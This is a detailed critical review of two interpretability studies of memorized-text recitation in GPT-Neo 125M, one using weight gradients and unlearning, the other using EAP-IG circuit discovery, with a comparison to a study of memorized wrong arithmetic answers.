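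$$-L(x^{\text{mem}};\theta) + D_{\text{KL}}\big[(x^{\text{non}};\theta),\,(x^{\text{non}};\theta_0)\big],$$

where $x^{\text{mem}}$ is a memorized paragraph, $x^{\text{non}}$ is a batch of non-memorized ones, $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. Minimizing the first term raises the loss on the memorized paragraph. The KL term holds the model's predictions on the other paragraphs close to the original ones.

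The gradients of this objective gave a map much like the earlier one for memorized text. In both, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 had the most prominent score. This similarity is not independent confirmation, because before any training the contrastive map should match the ordinary map for the same paragraphs. At the original weights, the KL term has a gradient of zero, for the same reason that plain EAP fails with KL divergence. This leaves only the gradient of the loss on the memorized paragraphs with its sign reversed, and taking absolute values removes the sign.

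Once the weights start to move, the KL term can steer training away from changes that disturb other text, but it does not affect which weights rank highest at the start. The selected weights are those to which memorized text is most sensitive, and many of them might be just as important for other text.

### Retraining 0.1% of the weights

The retraining test is the strongest part of the paper because it changes the model. Stoehr and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under the contrastive objective, froze the rest and took 10 training steps with Adam, a standard optimizer. For comparison, they also trained all the weights and, separately, a random 0.1%.

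They tried a second objective, which they call editing. It lowers the loss on a replacement continuation instead of raising the loss on the original. The replacement is the text the model generated after they changed one word of the prompt. The KL term stays the same.

The scores below are average exact matches after training, with a maximum of 50. For memorized text, a low score means the model no longer produces the original continuation. For other text, the score counts matches with the model's own earlier output, so a high score means little has changed.

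| Weights trained | Unlearning: memorized | Unlearning: other | Editing: memorized | Editing: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 | 25.65 | 37.57 |
| Top 0.1% by gradient | 26.75 | 45.84 | 33.65 | 38.67 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 | 49.80 | 44.86 |

In the unlearning test, training only the selected weights reduced recitation the most and disturbed other text the least. It beat training every weight by only 0.15 and 0.73 tokens, so it is safer to call the two equal, even though the latter trains a thousand times as many weights.

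The failure of the random weights is much less informative. Adam moves weights by similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small, so to a first approximation the change in loss is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradients of the trained weights. The top 0.1% has the largest possible sum for a set of that size, so over small steps, training it would change the loss more than training a random set, wherever the text is stored. A harder test would compare the top 0.1% with the weights that have the largest gradients on non-memorized text. If training those removed recitation just as well, the selected weights would be important for language in general.

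The random row is also odd. Training random weights hardly affected memorized text, yet the score for other text still fell to 44.86, the lowest of the three unlearning results. The row's two scores are the same under both objectives. The figure may show one run twice, or non-memorized continuations may be so fragile that almost any change to the model lowers their score by about five tokens. If the second explanation is right, a score of 45 is close to the best that any method could reach, and training the selected weights did almost no avoidable damage.

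Editing worked less well than unlearning. It disturbed other text by 11 or 12 tokens on average, compared with 4 or 5. Training all the weights shortened the original continuation by about 24 tokens, and training only the selected ones shortened it by about 16, so Stoehr's group somewhat overstate the result when they describe the two as performing equally well. Editing is a more demanding test of whether the selected weights are enough to rewrite the text, because it has to make one particular alternative more probable, while unlearning only has to make the original words less probable.

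The 600 matrices contain about 85 million weights, so the top 0.1% is about 85,000. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 has 49,152 weights, so even if all of them were selected, more than 40% of the selected weights would lie elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that a small fraction of the weights is enough to disrupt recitation, but it doesn't test that head on its own. The paper doesn't break down the selected weights by layer or matrix.

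The model could score 26.75 by reciting half of the paragraphs perfectly and failing at the first token on the others, or by going wrong in the middle of every one, so the score doesn't show that it forgot half of each paragraph. Because the exact match stops at the first mistake, the score also doesn't show whether the model recites the rest of the passage correctly after that.

### Head 2 in layer 1

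Head 2 in layer 1 is the third head in the second layer, since heads and layers are numbered from 0. Stoehr's group computed gradients with respect to activations to see which words the head responds to. These gradients give a separate score for each position in the text. For one newsletter form, the head's value activations had large gradients at "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Most other heads in the layer had larger gradients at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop.

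The head's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each earlier position, showed a similar pattern. When the model was about to produce its first new token, head 2 drew mostly on distinctive words, while heads 3 to 11 in the same layer drew more on punctuation and common words. The heads in layer 2 behaved quite differently.

These two observations overlap. Before its output matrix, a head produces $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ at position $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight for position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value activation there. If $g_i$ is the gradient at this output, the gradient for $v_j$ is

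$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\,g_i.$$

A word's value gradient includes the attention weights on that word, so it tends to be large when the head attends strongly to the word. The gradient for the value matrix sums these value gradients, each multiplied by the matrix's input at that position. All three results can therefore have the same explanation: the head attends strongly to a few rare words, and the loss is sensitive to the head's output.

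To check whether the preference for rare words was general, Stoehr and colleagues counted how often each of 34,562 distinct tokens occurs in their collection. They ranked the tokens in each prompt from rarest to most frequent, then added up each head's attention at each rank over 1,000 paragraphs. Head 2 had the strongest preference for rare tokens of any head in the layer, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency.

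A correlation this close to −1 partly reflects the averaging. Summing attention over 1,000 paragraphs removes most of the variation between individual words, so the head may well still attend to common words in particular cases. Ties in the ranking also exaggerate the trend. If "the" occurs five times in a prompt, all five share a rank, so the prompt has fewer than 50 ranks. Many prompts therefore lack the ranks for the most frequent tokens, which lowers the attention totals at those ranks for every head. Because this affects all 12 heads in the layer equally, it doesn't explain why head 2 differs from the others.

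The 1,000 paragraphs came from the whole collection, in which only about one paragraph in 30 is memorized. So the head seems to pick out rare words in any text, which suggests that its function is to read the prompt. Stoehr's group similarly suggests that the model might compute a signature for each paragraph from its rare words, then use the signature to look up the paragraph in its memory. Head 2 would help compute the signature, while other parts of the model would hold most of the text. The idea fits their evidence, but they don't test it by disabling the head or by training it alone.

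Eichin and colleagues later found that intervening on a single attention head stopped Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights from reciting memorized text. They compare this with fine-tuning one head in GPT-Neo, but that experiment trained high-gradient weights from the whole model.

### Changing one word of the prompt

In a separate experiment, Stoehr's group left the weights unchanged and looked for the prompt tokens on which recitation depends. They replaced each of the 50 tokens in turn with a random one, let the model continue, and measured how far the exact match fell.

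A single word can matter a great deal, even far from the end of the prompt. In the newsletter form, replacing "email" reduced the exact match by 45 tokens, although the word comes about 20 tokens before the continuation starts. Other memorized paragraphs contain similar cases. These cases partly explain the interest in head 2, which also draws on words such as "email".

Most replacements did much less damage to memorized text. Averaged over all positions in 50 paragraphs, changing one token reduced the exact match by 12.19 tokens for memorized text and 33.12 for non-memorized text. The second figure must refer to the model's own original continuation, because the non-memorized paragraphs had at most 10 correct tokens to lose. So recitation depends heavily on a few words and survives changes to most of the others. In both groups, changing words near the end of the prompt had more effect, as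 the researchers expected.

The model's confidence probably explains much of the large difference in the averages. If the model gives "north" a probability of 0.95 and the next most likely word 0.02, a slightly different prompt will rarely change their order, but it often will if the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28. Once one word differs, the model continues from that word, and exact match doesn't count anything after it. Stoehr's group give much the same explanation, writing that non-memorized text can "slip off" into continuations that are about equally likely. The result shows that memorized continuations are stable, but not whether this depends on many weights or only a few. Lasy and colleagues later contrasted this finding with how easily they could disrupt recitation by patching.

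In the abstract, Stoehr and his co-authors also state that memorized continuations are harder to unlearn than non-memorized ones. However, they never tried to unlearn non-memorized continuations, since the KL term in both objectives protects them. The closest evidence is the random row of the retraining table, where other text lost about five tokens and memorized text lost 0.2. Memorized text was therefore less sensitive to more or less arbitrary changes, but it's not clear that deliberate unlearning would give the same result.

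The printed examples also show that exact match can be misleading. One prompt comes from a sign-up form for the magazine *The Nation*, and the memorized continuation starts with "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prompt, the model wrote "03" in place of the first two words, then reproduced the rest of the printed passage. The exact match is 0, but the model clearly still has the passage memorized. In the baseball example, the altered prompt instead led to a strange passage about "the Koehlers" and Yamaha, with little of the trademark notice left.

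Stoehr's group describe the altered continuations as mostly valid in grammar and meaning. This is true of the newsletter examples but less true of the baseball text and the code, where one continuation breaks off in garbled JavaScript. These continuations were the targets for editing, so some of the difficulty of editing may come from training the model to produce odd text, or text almost identical to the original.

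### The patching results in the appendix

In the appendix, Stoehr's group used the same altered prompts to study activations. For each paragraph, they took the prompt token whose replacement most disrupted the continuation and the first continuation token that changed. They computed activation gradients at both positions and found large values for the keys and queries in layer 2. Head 2 is in a different layer, and the part of the attention mechanism that stood out earlier was the value matrix.

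They then patched activations at the position of the replaced word, in both directions, and measured the change in loss at the first affected token. The figure shows results for the queries, keys and values of the attention heads, averaged over 50 paragraphs. It leaves out the MLP blocks, so the experiment couldn't have shown that an MLP block was important.

The size of the effect depended strongly on the direction of patching. For patching activations from the altered prompt into a run on the memorized one (noising), the colour scale for the change in loss ends at about 0.08, enough to lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.83. In the opposite direction (denoising), the scale extends to about 0.6, enough to multiply or divide a probability by 1.8. So none of these activations was individually necessary for recitation, but restoring a single one could partly bring back the memorized token.

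Saturation could produce this asymmetry by itself. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the memorized one a probability of 0.99. A patch that lowers that token's logit by 1 relative to the other raises the loss by only 0.017. If the probability starts at 0.5, a patch that raises the relative logit by 1 lowers the loss by 0.38, so a logit change of the same size has 22 times the effect on the loss. Backup components could add to the asymmetry. The small values for noising are therefore poor evidence that memorization is spread across many components.

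Stoehr and colleagues give two different answers to whether patching and weight gradients pick out the same parts of the model. In the related-work section, they write that the patching methods in the appendix "point to other components", but in the limitations section they write that their different methods "point to similar model components and mechanisms". They don't name any components from the patching figure in either section.

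The first statement is more specific and fits the other appendix result, where the large activation gradients were in layer 2. The second fits the main text, in which weight gradients, value gradients and attention weights all point to head 2 in layer 1. But those measurements share terms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The case for head 2 still needs an experiment that changes only that head and checks the effect on the recitation.

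## Circuit discovery on the same model

Lasy and colleagues chose GPT-Neo 125M to compare their results with those of Stoehr's group. They also used 50-token prompts and continuations, but with different text. They searched about 16 million passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile and kept the 4,047 that the model continued without an error. Wikipedia's regular structure made it easier to build the pairs of contrasting prompts that patching requires.

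Most of the printed examples are short biographies of athletes, in which one sentence gives the nationality and sport and the next names a competition. A model that has learned this pattern could complete some of these articles correctly without having memorized them. Cooper and colleagues found almost no such false positives at 50 tokens, but they tested only 5,000 unseen passages, and a false-positive rate of one in 4,000 would produce just one or two in a sample that size. GPT-Neo is far smaller than the model they tested, so it is presumably worse at predicting text it hasn't memorized. Even so, it may have completed some of the 4,047 passages without having memorized them.

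### Where a recitation breaks off

To get two prompts that lead to different next tokens, the researchers looked for where each recitation starts to fail. They shortened the prompt step by step, let the model continue, and compared its output with the real text using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences two texts share. BLEU allows for small differences that would end an exact match. They stopped when the score dropped sharply, with a threshold of 0.3.

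One passage is about Franz Beckert, who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. The real article continues with its references and the category "1907 births". Given the shortened prompt, the model instead wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin, and the BLEU score was 0.02.

At such a point, the memorized token is the one that comes next in the real text, and the predicted token is the one the model ranks highest, which departs from the passage. The predicted token's logit is higher by 1.36 on average, which makes it about four times as likely as the memorized token.

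The experiments therefore use prompts on the border of recitation. This avoids much of the saturation problem, because the model does not yet give the memorized token a probability near 1. But the edges that matter for these prompts may differ from those that matter when the model has the full 50-token prompt and recites with high confidence.

### Two kinds of prompt pair

Lasy and colleagues built two datasets from these divergence points. The examples below are theirs, with dots where they shortened the text.

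| Dataset | Clean prompt | Model's next token | Corrupted prompt | Model's next token | Memorized token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization Decision | Kim Woon-sung … is a South Korean fencer | who | Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter | . | . |
| Memorization Decision | József Farkas is a … wrestler. He competed | in | Istvan Zsolt was a … football referee. He officiated | at | at |
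| Branch Comparison | Fazalur Rehman … is a Pakistani field | hockey | Fazalur Rehman … is a Pakistani politician | who | hockey |
| Branch Comparison | Marek … is a Polish weightlifter. | He | Marek … is a Polish weightlifter who | competed | He |

Memorization Decision is about whether the model takes the memorized token. The clean prompt is a memorized passage cut at its divergence point. The article on the fencer, for example, continues with a full stop, but the model prefers "who". The corrupted prompt comes from a passage that the model has not memorized but that leads it to the same token, here a full stop. The researchers picked the candidate closest in meaning to the clean prompt, as measured by GPT-Neo's own representations.

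"Clean" usually refers to the prompt that produces the behaviour under study, but in Memorization Decision the *corrupted* prompt produces the memorized token. Noising should therefore make the memorized token more likely, and denoising should make it less likely. The paper describes denoising inconsistently. Its summary of the tasks describes it as removing memorization, while the text on the same experiment describes it as a way to "induce memorization".

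Branch Comparison covers what happens after the model has taken the memorized token. Both prompts start with the same shortened passage. The clean prompt then adds the memorized token ("field"), and the corrupted prompt adds the model's own choice ("politician"). The target is now the next memorized token, "hockey". The labels have their usual meaning here, so noising should stop the recitation and denoising should restore it.

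### From 14 edges to 5,614

The researchers scored every edge with EAP-IG, then used a binary search to find the smallest number of edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The search requires choosing an objective, whose gradients are used to rank the edges, and a metric, which is used to judge whether the resulting circuit is good enough. "Logit difference" below means the memorized token's logit minus the predicted token's.

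| Dataset and direction | Objective | Metric | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization Decision, noising | logit difference | logit difference | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| | memorized logit | logit difference | 332 | 1.02% | 0.89 |
| | logit difference | memorized logit | 3,769 | 11.60% | 0.86 |
| | memorized logit | memorized logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
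| Memorization Decision, denoising | logit difference | predicted logit | 5,614 | 17.28% | 0.93 |
| | memorized logit | predicted logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Branch Comparison, noising | minus memorized logit | memorized logit | 78 | 0.24% | 0.96 |
| | minus memorized logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Branch Comparison, denoising | minus memorized logit | memorized logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
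| | minus memorized logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

The circuits of 141 and 14 edges make memorization look compact, but for Memorization Decision, compact circuits appear only when the metric is the logit difference. If the metric is the memorized token's own logit, the same objective needs 3,769 edges, 27 times as many as the 141-edge circuit. The logit difference can rise because the full stop's logit rises or because the logit of "who" falls, so a small circuit may mainly lower the logit of "who". Raising the memorized token's logit takes at least 5.92% of the edges, as does denoising. The researchers considered circuits with 5% or more of the edges too noisy to test further.

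The Branch Comparison circuits vary less, but they also shrink when the metric gets easier. Accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which a given token is the model's top prediction. A patch can lower it just by raising any other token above "hockey".

Noising is also a lenient test, because a circuit scores well if corrupting it alone spoils the task. Hanna and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the circuit has to perform the task while everything outside it is corrupted. This difference may help explain a contrast with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where EAP-IG needed substantially more edges than ACDC to reach similar faithfulness. With circuits as small as ACDC's, EAP-IG kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models tested, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Given those results, a 14-edge EAP-IG circuit with a faithfulness of 0.98 is surprising, and an easy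 test seems a likelier explanation than an unusually good search.

Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of the 14-edge circuit. They compared all their circuits with random sets of edges, which had a faithfulness close to zero, so the result doesn't hold for just any 14 edges. But random edges are a weak baseline. The percentages in the table imply a total of 32,491 edges, the same as in GPT-2 small, and about 96% of those lead into attention heads. A random set of 14 therefore contains, on average, about half an edge into an MLP block or the final output. The edges that matter most for predicting ordinary text would be a stronger baseline.

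### A faithfulness of 0.41

The researchers tested the Branch Comparison circuits on Memorization Decision to find out whether the same edges serve both tasks. The results for the 14-edge circuit show that a faithfulness score can leave out a lot of information about a circuit.

With all edges clean, the average logit difference is −1.36, so the model prefers the predicted token. With all edges corrupted, it is 4.32 in favour of the memorized token. Noising the 14 edges should move the difference from the first value towards the second, and it reaches 0.98. The score is the share of the distance covered:

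$$\frac{0.98-(-1.36)}{4.32-(-1.36)} = \frac{2.34}{5.68} = 0.41.$$

(The formula printed in the paper, which is Hanna and colleagues' $(m-b')/(b-b')$, would give 0.59. For noising, the researchers evidently measured from the clean end.)

The patch scored 0.41, and the logit difference changed sign in favour of the memorized token, but only because the predicted token's logit fell further (from 13.02 to 7.70) than the memorized token's (from 11.66 to 8.68). The memorized token's logit is 13.74 on the corrupted prompts, so the patch moved it in the wrong direction. The researchers note that the circuit does not promote the memorized token.

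The paper's other figures make the result look worse. The average log-probability of the predicted token drops from −5.55 to −21.82. Since the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, the memorized token's average must drop from −6.91 to −20.84, which means its typical probability falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The patch was supposed to make the model predict the memorized token, but it made that token about a million times less probable, and some third token must have become the most probable.

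These probabilities need some caution because the predicted token on clean prompts typically has a probability of only one in 250. That is oddly low for a token defined as the model's most likely one, and the paper doesn't explain it. Still, the probabilities change in the same direction with the larger circuits. The 141-edge Branch Comparison circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.73 on this test, also makes the memorized token less probable than before, with an average log-probability of −8.65.

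In denoising, the predicted token's logit should rise from 9.4 to 13.02. The 78-edge circuit raises it to 10.79, for a faithfulness of 0.38. The 14-edge circuit lowers it to 8.06, but the paper also reports its faithfulness as 0.38, apparently omitting a minus sign.

### The transfer that worked

The Memorization Decision circuits did much better on Branch Comparison. Noising the 141-edge circuit cut accuracy on the memorized token from 97.35% to 12.93%. Corrupting every edge cut it to 13.26%, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.00. Some accuracy remains presumably because the two branches sometimes continue with the same word.

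Denoising with the same circuit raised memorized-token accuracy from 13.26% to 68.87%, and the 332-edge circuit raised it to 88.00%. This is the paper's best result. About 1% of the edges restored the correct next token on most prompts, in a dataset that wasn't used to choose those edges. A rise in accuracy is also much less likely to happen by chance than a fall, because the patched model has to rank one particular token first.

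Lasy and colleagues conclude from the two sets of transfer results that circuits that start a recitation can also keep it going, while circuits that only keep it going cannot start one. The design of the datasets could also explain these results. In a Branch Comparison pair, the two prompts differ only in the last token. This kind of transformer computes the activations at each position from that position and the ones before it, so the two runs' activations differ only at the last position. Patching therefore can't detect an edge that acts only at earlier positions, such as one that carries information about the name "Fazalur Rehman" while the model processes the name.

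The prompts in a Memorization Decision pair differ in the name, the sport and sometimes the sentence structure, so the search can pick up edges that are active anywhere in the prompt, including those that carry information about the last word. It would not be surprising if such a circuit also worked on pairs that differ only in the last word, or if a circuit found from those pairs failed when the whole prompt changes. The same asymmetry would probably appear between any two datasets built this way, even if neither involved memorized text.

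### GitHub, email and Common Crawl

The researchers then tested the 14-edge Branch Comparison circuit and the 141-edge Memorization Decision circuit on three other parts of the Pile: code from GitHub, emails from Enron, and web pages from Common Crawl. Because of limited computing resources, they ran only the Branch Comparison task. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the memorized token, followed by that of the predicted token, both in percent.

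| Text | Fully clean | Fully corrupted | Noising, 14 edges | Noising, 141 edges | Denoising, 14 edges | Denoising, 141 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 77.57 / 10.89 | 9.87 / 85.49 | 10.17 / 35.96 | 9.25 / 58.02 | 31.49 / 12.81 | 50.04 / 10.68 |
| Emails | 86.41 / 20.66 | 19.55 / 79.63 | 20.47 / 60.42 | 3.28 / 57.29 | 22.84 / 14.78 | 51.53 / 22.84 |
| Common Crawl | 90.54 / 4.82 | 5.24 / 82.32 | 4.46 / 17.98 | 5.24 / 44.64 | 23.81 / 8.15 | 47.38 / 7.74 |

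Noising successfully lowers memorized-token accuracy everywhere, but on Common Crawl, patching the 14-edge circuit mostly broke the model's prediction and only occasionally switched it to the other branch. Memorized-token accuracy fell from 90.54% to 4.46%, about the same as under full corruption. But the predicted token became the first choice only 17.98% of the time, compared with 82.32% under full corruption. On at least 77% of the prompts, the patched model chose a token from neither branch.

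The email results contain another sign of damage. With every edge corrupted, the model still gives the memorized token on 19.55% of the pairs. Noising only the 141-edge circuit lowers this to 3.28%, which the paper counts as surpassing the target. In most of that 19.55%, the clean and corrupted prompts presumably have the same next token, yet the model gets it wrong when the two runs are mixed.

For denoising, the faithfulness score depends on the predicted token, whose accuracy should fall back to its clean value. On Common Crawl, the 14-edge circuit brings it from 82.32% down to 8.15%, against a clean value of 4.82%, so

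$$\frac{82.32-8.15}{82.32-4.82} = 0.96.$$

However, the purpose was to restore the recitation, and memorized-token accuracy reaches only 23.81%, compared with 90.54% on clean input. The same calculation gives 0.22 for this accuracy. On at least about 68% of the prompts, the model again produced neither token. A circuit can get a near-perfect score here by stopping the model from following the wrong branch, even if it rarely returns the model to the right one.

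The email result is weaker still, with a gain of about 3 percentage points in memorized-token accuracy for the 14-edge circuit. The 141-edge circuit is consistently better and recovers roughly half of the lost accuracy on all three kinds of text. That is a real effect, since random damage would not produce the memorized token half the time. (The paper's appendix undersells it. It quotes 10.68%, 22.84% and 7.74% as the accuracies after denoising, which are the figures for the predicted token.)

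Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from denoising are modest. They suggest that preventing a recitation may only require promoting alternative tokens, while starting one depends more on the kind of text, and they conclude that only prevention transfers across domains. This is plausible, but it doesn't require a special mechanism for preventing memorization. Only one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary continues the recitation, so a patch that makes almost any other token the most likely will prevent it.

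### Recall, or a choice between "." and "who"?

In Memorization Decision, the sentence that supplies the memorized token is not memorized. The model puts a full stop after "Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter" through whatever process normally ends such a sentence. Patching the resulting activations into the sentence about the fencer makes that sentence end too. This procedure does not require the model to recall the fencer's article, so the 141 edges could just carry the choice of "." over "who".

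This could be tested with pairs of biographies the model has not memorized, one it continues with a full stop and one it continues with "who". If the search then found mostly the same 141 edges, the circuit would be about how sentences end. The researchers did not run this control. Choosing corrupted sentences with a similar meaning doesn't replace it, because that removes other differences between the prompts but leaves the difference between "." and "who".

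Branch Comparison has much the same weakness. Almost any English language model would rank "hockey" high after "is a Pakistani field", whoever the sentence is about. Replacing the athlete's name with an invented one would show how much of the 97.35% accuracy depends on having memorized the article.

Recitation may partly consist of ordinary choices like these. If a full stop leads into the memorized article and "who" leads out of it, the edges that determine the choice do seem to control whether the article appears. Finding them might help someone block a recitation, but it would reveal very little about where the article is stored. All the reported metrics also cover only a single token. The researchers didn't let the patched model keep writing, so it is unclear whether a model pushed onto the memorized branch would go on to recite the passage.

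### Zeros and averages

As a further check, Lasy and colleagues replaced the activations on the circuits' edges with zeros or with averages over a dataset, instead of values from the paired prompt. If a circuit controls recitation, one might expect disabling it in these other ways to have a similar effect.

For the Memorization Decision circuit, noising started from a logit difference of −1.36, and the target was again 4.32. Patching from the paired prompts reached 4.1. Patching with zeros reached only 1.04, while using averages over the corrupted prompts reached 2.22 and averages over the clean prompts 2.36. The researchers call this poor faithfulness and infer that the circuit's effect depends heavily on their specially made pairs.

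On the clean prompts, the model gives the predicted token a higher logit than the memorized one, so the clean averages should contain little that favours the memorized token. Yet they move the logit difference about 65% of the way to the target. Much of the circuit's effect may therefore come from removing the information that made the model predict "who" after this particular prompt, without adding anything that promotes the full stop. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit is small only when the metric is the logit difference.

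Even the paired prompts failed in the denoising direction. Patching with them should have raised the predicted token's logit from 9.4 to 13.02, but it lowered the logit to 7.6. Zeros came closer to the target, at 10.70, and both averages gave logits below −1.

With the Branch Comparison circuit, patching in zeros or averages reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The memorized token was the model's first choice on at most 0.05% of prompts after noising, and the predicted token on at most 0.15% after denoising. Since low accuracy is the goal in both cases, the faithfulness formula would give these runs a score of about 1.15, better than perfect. The researchers rightly treat them as failures, because a patched model that almost never gives the expected word has probably stopped producing sensible text. This suggests that these 14 edges are necessary for ordinary prediction as well as for recitation.

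They argue that zeros and averages often create activations unlike anything the model normally computes, so poor results are to be expected. This is a fair defence, because zeroing an important edge can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the task. But it also means the check can't confirm the circuits. The missing measurement is the effect of the same patches on text the model has not memorized.

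### Which heads are in the circuits?

Lasy and colleagues report the number of edges and the scores for their circuits, but don't name any of the heads, MLP blocks or edges in them. So readers can't tell from the paper whether the circuits include head 2 in layer 1, which Stoehr's group had singled out, whether they lie mostly in the lower or the upper layers, or whether the 14-edge circuit is part of the 141-edge one. The researchers have released their code and data, so it should be possible to identify the components and edges by repeating the search.

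Even with the lists, one would want to know how stable they are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source, and that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures stability with Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On a year-comparison task, changing how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used lowered the similarity to a typical circuit to 0.086.

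The choice of method also matters. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with a simpler baseline, Clean-Corrupted, and found EAP-IG better on only one of six tasks in GPT-2 small. Yet on one of those tasks in a Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found an overlap of 0.071 between the two methods' circuits. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that two methods of similar quality can select almost entirely different edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent study of how models represent living things, therefore checks whether its EAP-IG circuits stay the same across samples. Lasy's experiments on GPT-Neo do not include this check.

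The researchers acknowledge several limits. They relied on EAP-IG alone, which only approximates the effect of patching. This affects their choice of edges more than the reported scores, which they measured with real patches. They studied one small model, and all their test data came from the Pile. They also leave open whether the circuits reflect memorization in general, a peculiarity of Wikipedia, or artifacts of how they built the pairs. They write that the 14-edge circuit may be a critical but incomplete component of the mechanism. The transfer and ablation results support this caution, and also the stronger conclusion that the 14-edge circuit has not been shown to be specific to memorized text at all.

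### Circuits for memorized wrong answers

Memorization is easier to separate from ordinary prediction when the memorized answer is wrong. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a false answer. Every digit of a false answer differed from the correct one, so the model could learn these answers only by memorizing them. In a second task, the model had to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on, again with some false answers. The trained models reproduced the false answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

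Du and colleagues used plain EAP to find one circuit for the memorized false answers and another for correct answers to new problems. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new problems was often a subset of the memorization circuit. They conclude that memorization builds on the mechanisms the model already uses for reasoning.

The overlap alone is weak support for this. On the addition task, the memorization circuit took up a very large share of the model's edges, so a smaller circuit would fall mostly inside it by chance. The corrupted input was also another random problem from the same group. Two such problems usually differ in most of their digits, so both searches would pick up the edges that read the digits.

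Their interventions are better evidence. In the two-fact task, removing the detectable trace of the intermediate person, Adam's mentor, from the residual stream made the false answer substantially less probable, even though the model could in principle have memorized that answer without working out who the mentor was. The drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

In the addition task, they transferred MLP activations into the finished model from a copy saved before it had memorized the false answers. Recall of the false answers dropped sharply, while accuracy on new sums stayed at 100%. For the memorized sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron had an activation of 2.07 in the early copy and 0.18 in the finished model. The neuron's general pattern of activity across other sums had barely changed.

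Memorization had therefore changed the values that existing components computed for particular inputs. A list of edges doesn't include those values, so two circuits can contain the same edges even when one produces a memorized answer and the other a calculated one. These were tiny models recalling single wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to passages of Wikipedia in GPT-Neo. But the result does make it more plausible that the edges Lasy's group found are ones the model also uses for text it hasn't memorized.

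## Whether the two GPT-Neo studies contradict each other

Lasy and colleagues found it easier to stop the model reciting memorized text than to make it start. In their conclusion, they write that this contradicts Stoehr and colleagues, who had reported that memorized continuations are harder to disrupt than other text. They think the results differ probably because they searched for specific paths of computation, while Stoehr's group used gradients to look for important weights.

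They also suggest that both findings could be true if a compact "trigger" circuit controls when the model uses memorized content and a more spread-out system stores it. On this view, patching disrupts the trigger, while the weights that Stoehr's group found belong to the storage, which is harder to change. Developers might then prevent recitation more effectively by targeting the trigger than by trying to remove the stored text.

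The two studies' main findings are compatible whether or not the model has separate parts for these two jobs, though it may well have them.

### Two comparisons that can both be true

Stoehr's group compared disrupting memorized text with disrupting other text. Lasy's group compared stopping a recitation with starting one. If $D$ stands for how hard it is to make each change, the two findings are

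$$D_{\text{disrupt other text}} < D_{\text{stop recitation}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{stop recitation}} < D_{\text{start recitation}}.$$

These results fit a plausible order of difficulty. A small change can stop a model from producing a sentence it predicted with low confidence. Stopping it from producing the memorized ferry sentence should take a larger change. Getting it to produce that sentence after a different opening should be harder still, because only one continuation counts as success.

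The studies also differ in almost everything they measured:

| | Stoehr and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | disrupting memorized text or other text | stopping recitation or starting it |
| Memorized text | 442 paragraphs from across the Pile | 4,047 Wikipedia passages |
| Starting point | full 50-token prompt | shortened prompt, on the border of recitation |
| Unit | prompt tokens and weights | edges |
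| Intervention | replacing a token, or retraining 0.1% of the weights | patching activations from a second prompt |
| Outcome | correct tokens before the first mistake, up to 50 | the next token |

Part of the supposed contradiction comes from a misreading. When Stoehr's group retrained the top 0.1% of weights, the average recitation fell by roughly half, about as much as it did when the whole model was retrained. Lasy's group write that memorized passages "resisted modification" even when Stoehr's group targeted those weights. The misreading may come from the statement in Stoehr's abstract that memorized continuations are harder to unlearn, a claim Stoehr's group never tested.

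Lasy's finding that stopping recitation is easier than restoring it also holds for only one of their two datasets. In Branch Comparison, stopping the recitation by noising took 78 edges and restoring it by denoising took 141, when they judged success by the memorized token's logit. In Memorization Decision, where noising produces the memorized token and denoising removes it, 141 edges were enough to make the model prefer the memorized token, while removing that preference took at least 1,923. The metrics differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two directions, but it doesn't support the general claim that stopping is easier.

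The length of the outcome makes a surprisingly large difference. Suppose that replacing a prompt word gives each later token the same chance $q$ of changing. The expected number of tokens before the first change is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{50}(1-q)^k.$$

After a random replacement, memorized text kept 37.81 of its 50 tokens on average and other text kept 16.88. In this simple model, these averages give $q$ of about 1.1% and 5.2%, so the next token alone would be unchanged about 99% of the time for memorized text and 95% for other text. Real changes are not spread so evenly, but a 50-token measure can turn a small difference per token into a large one.

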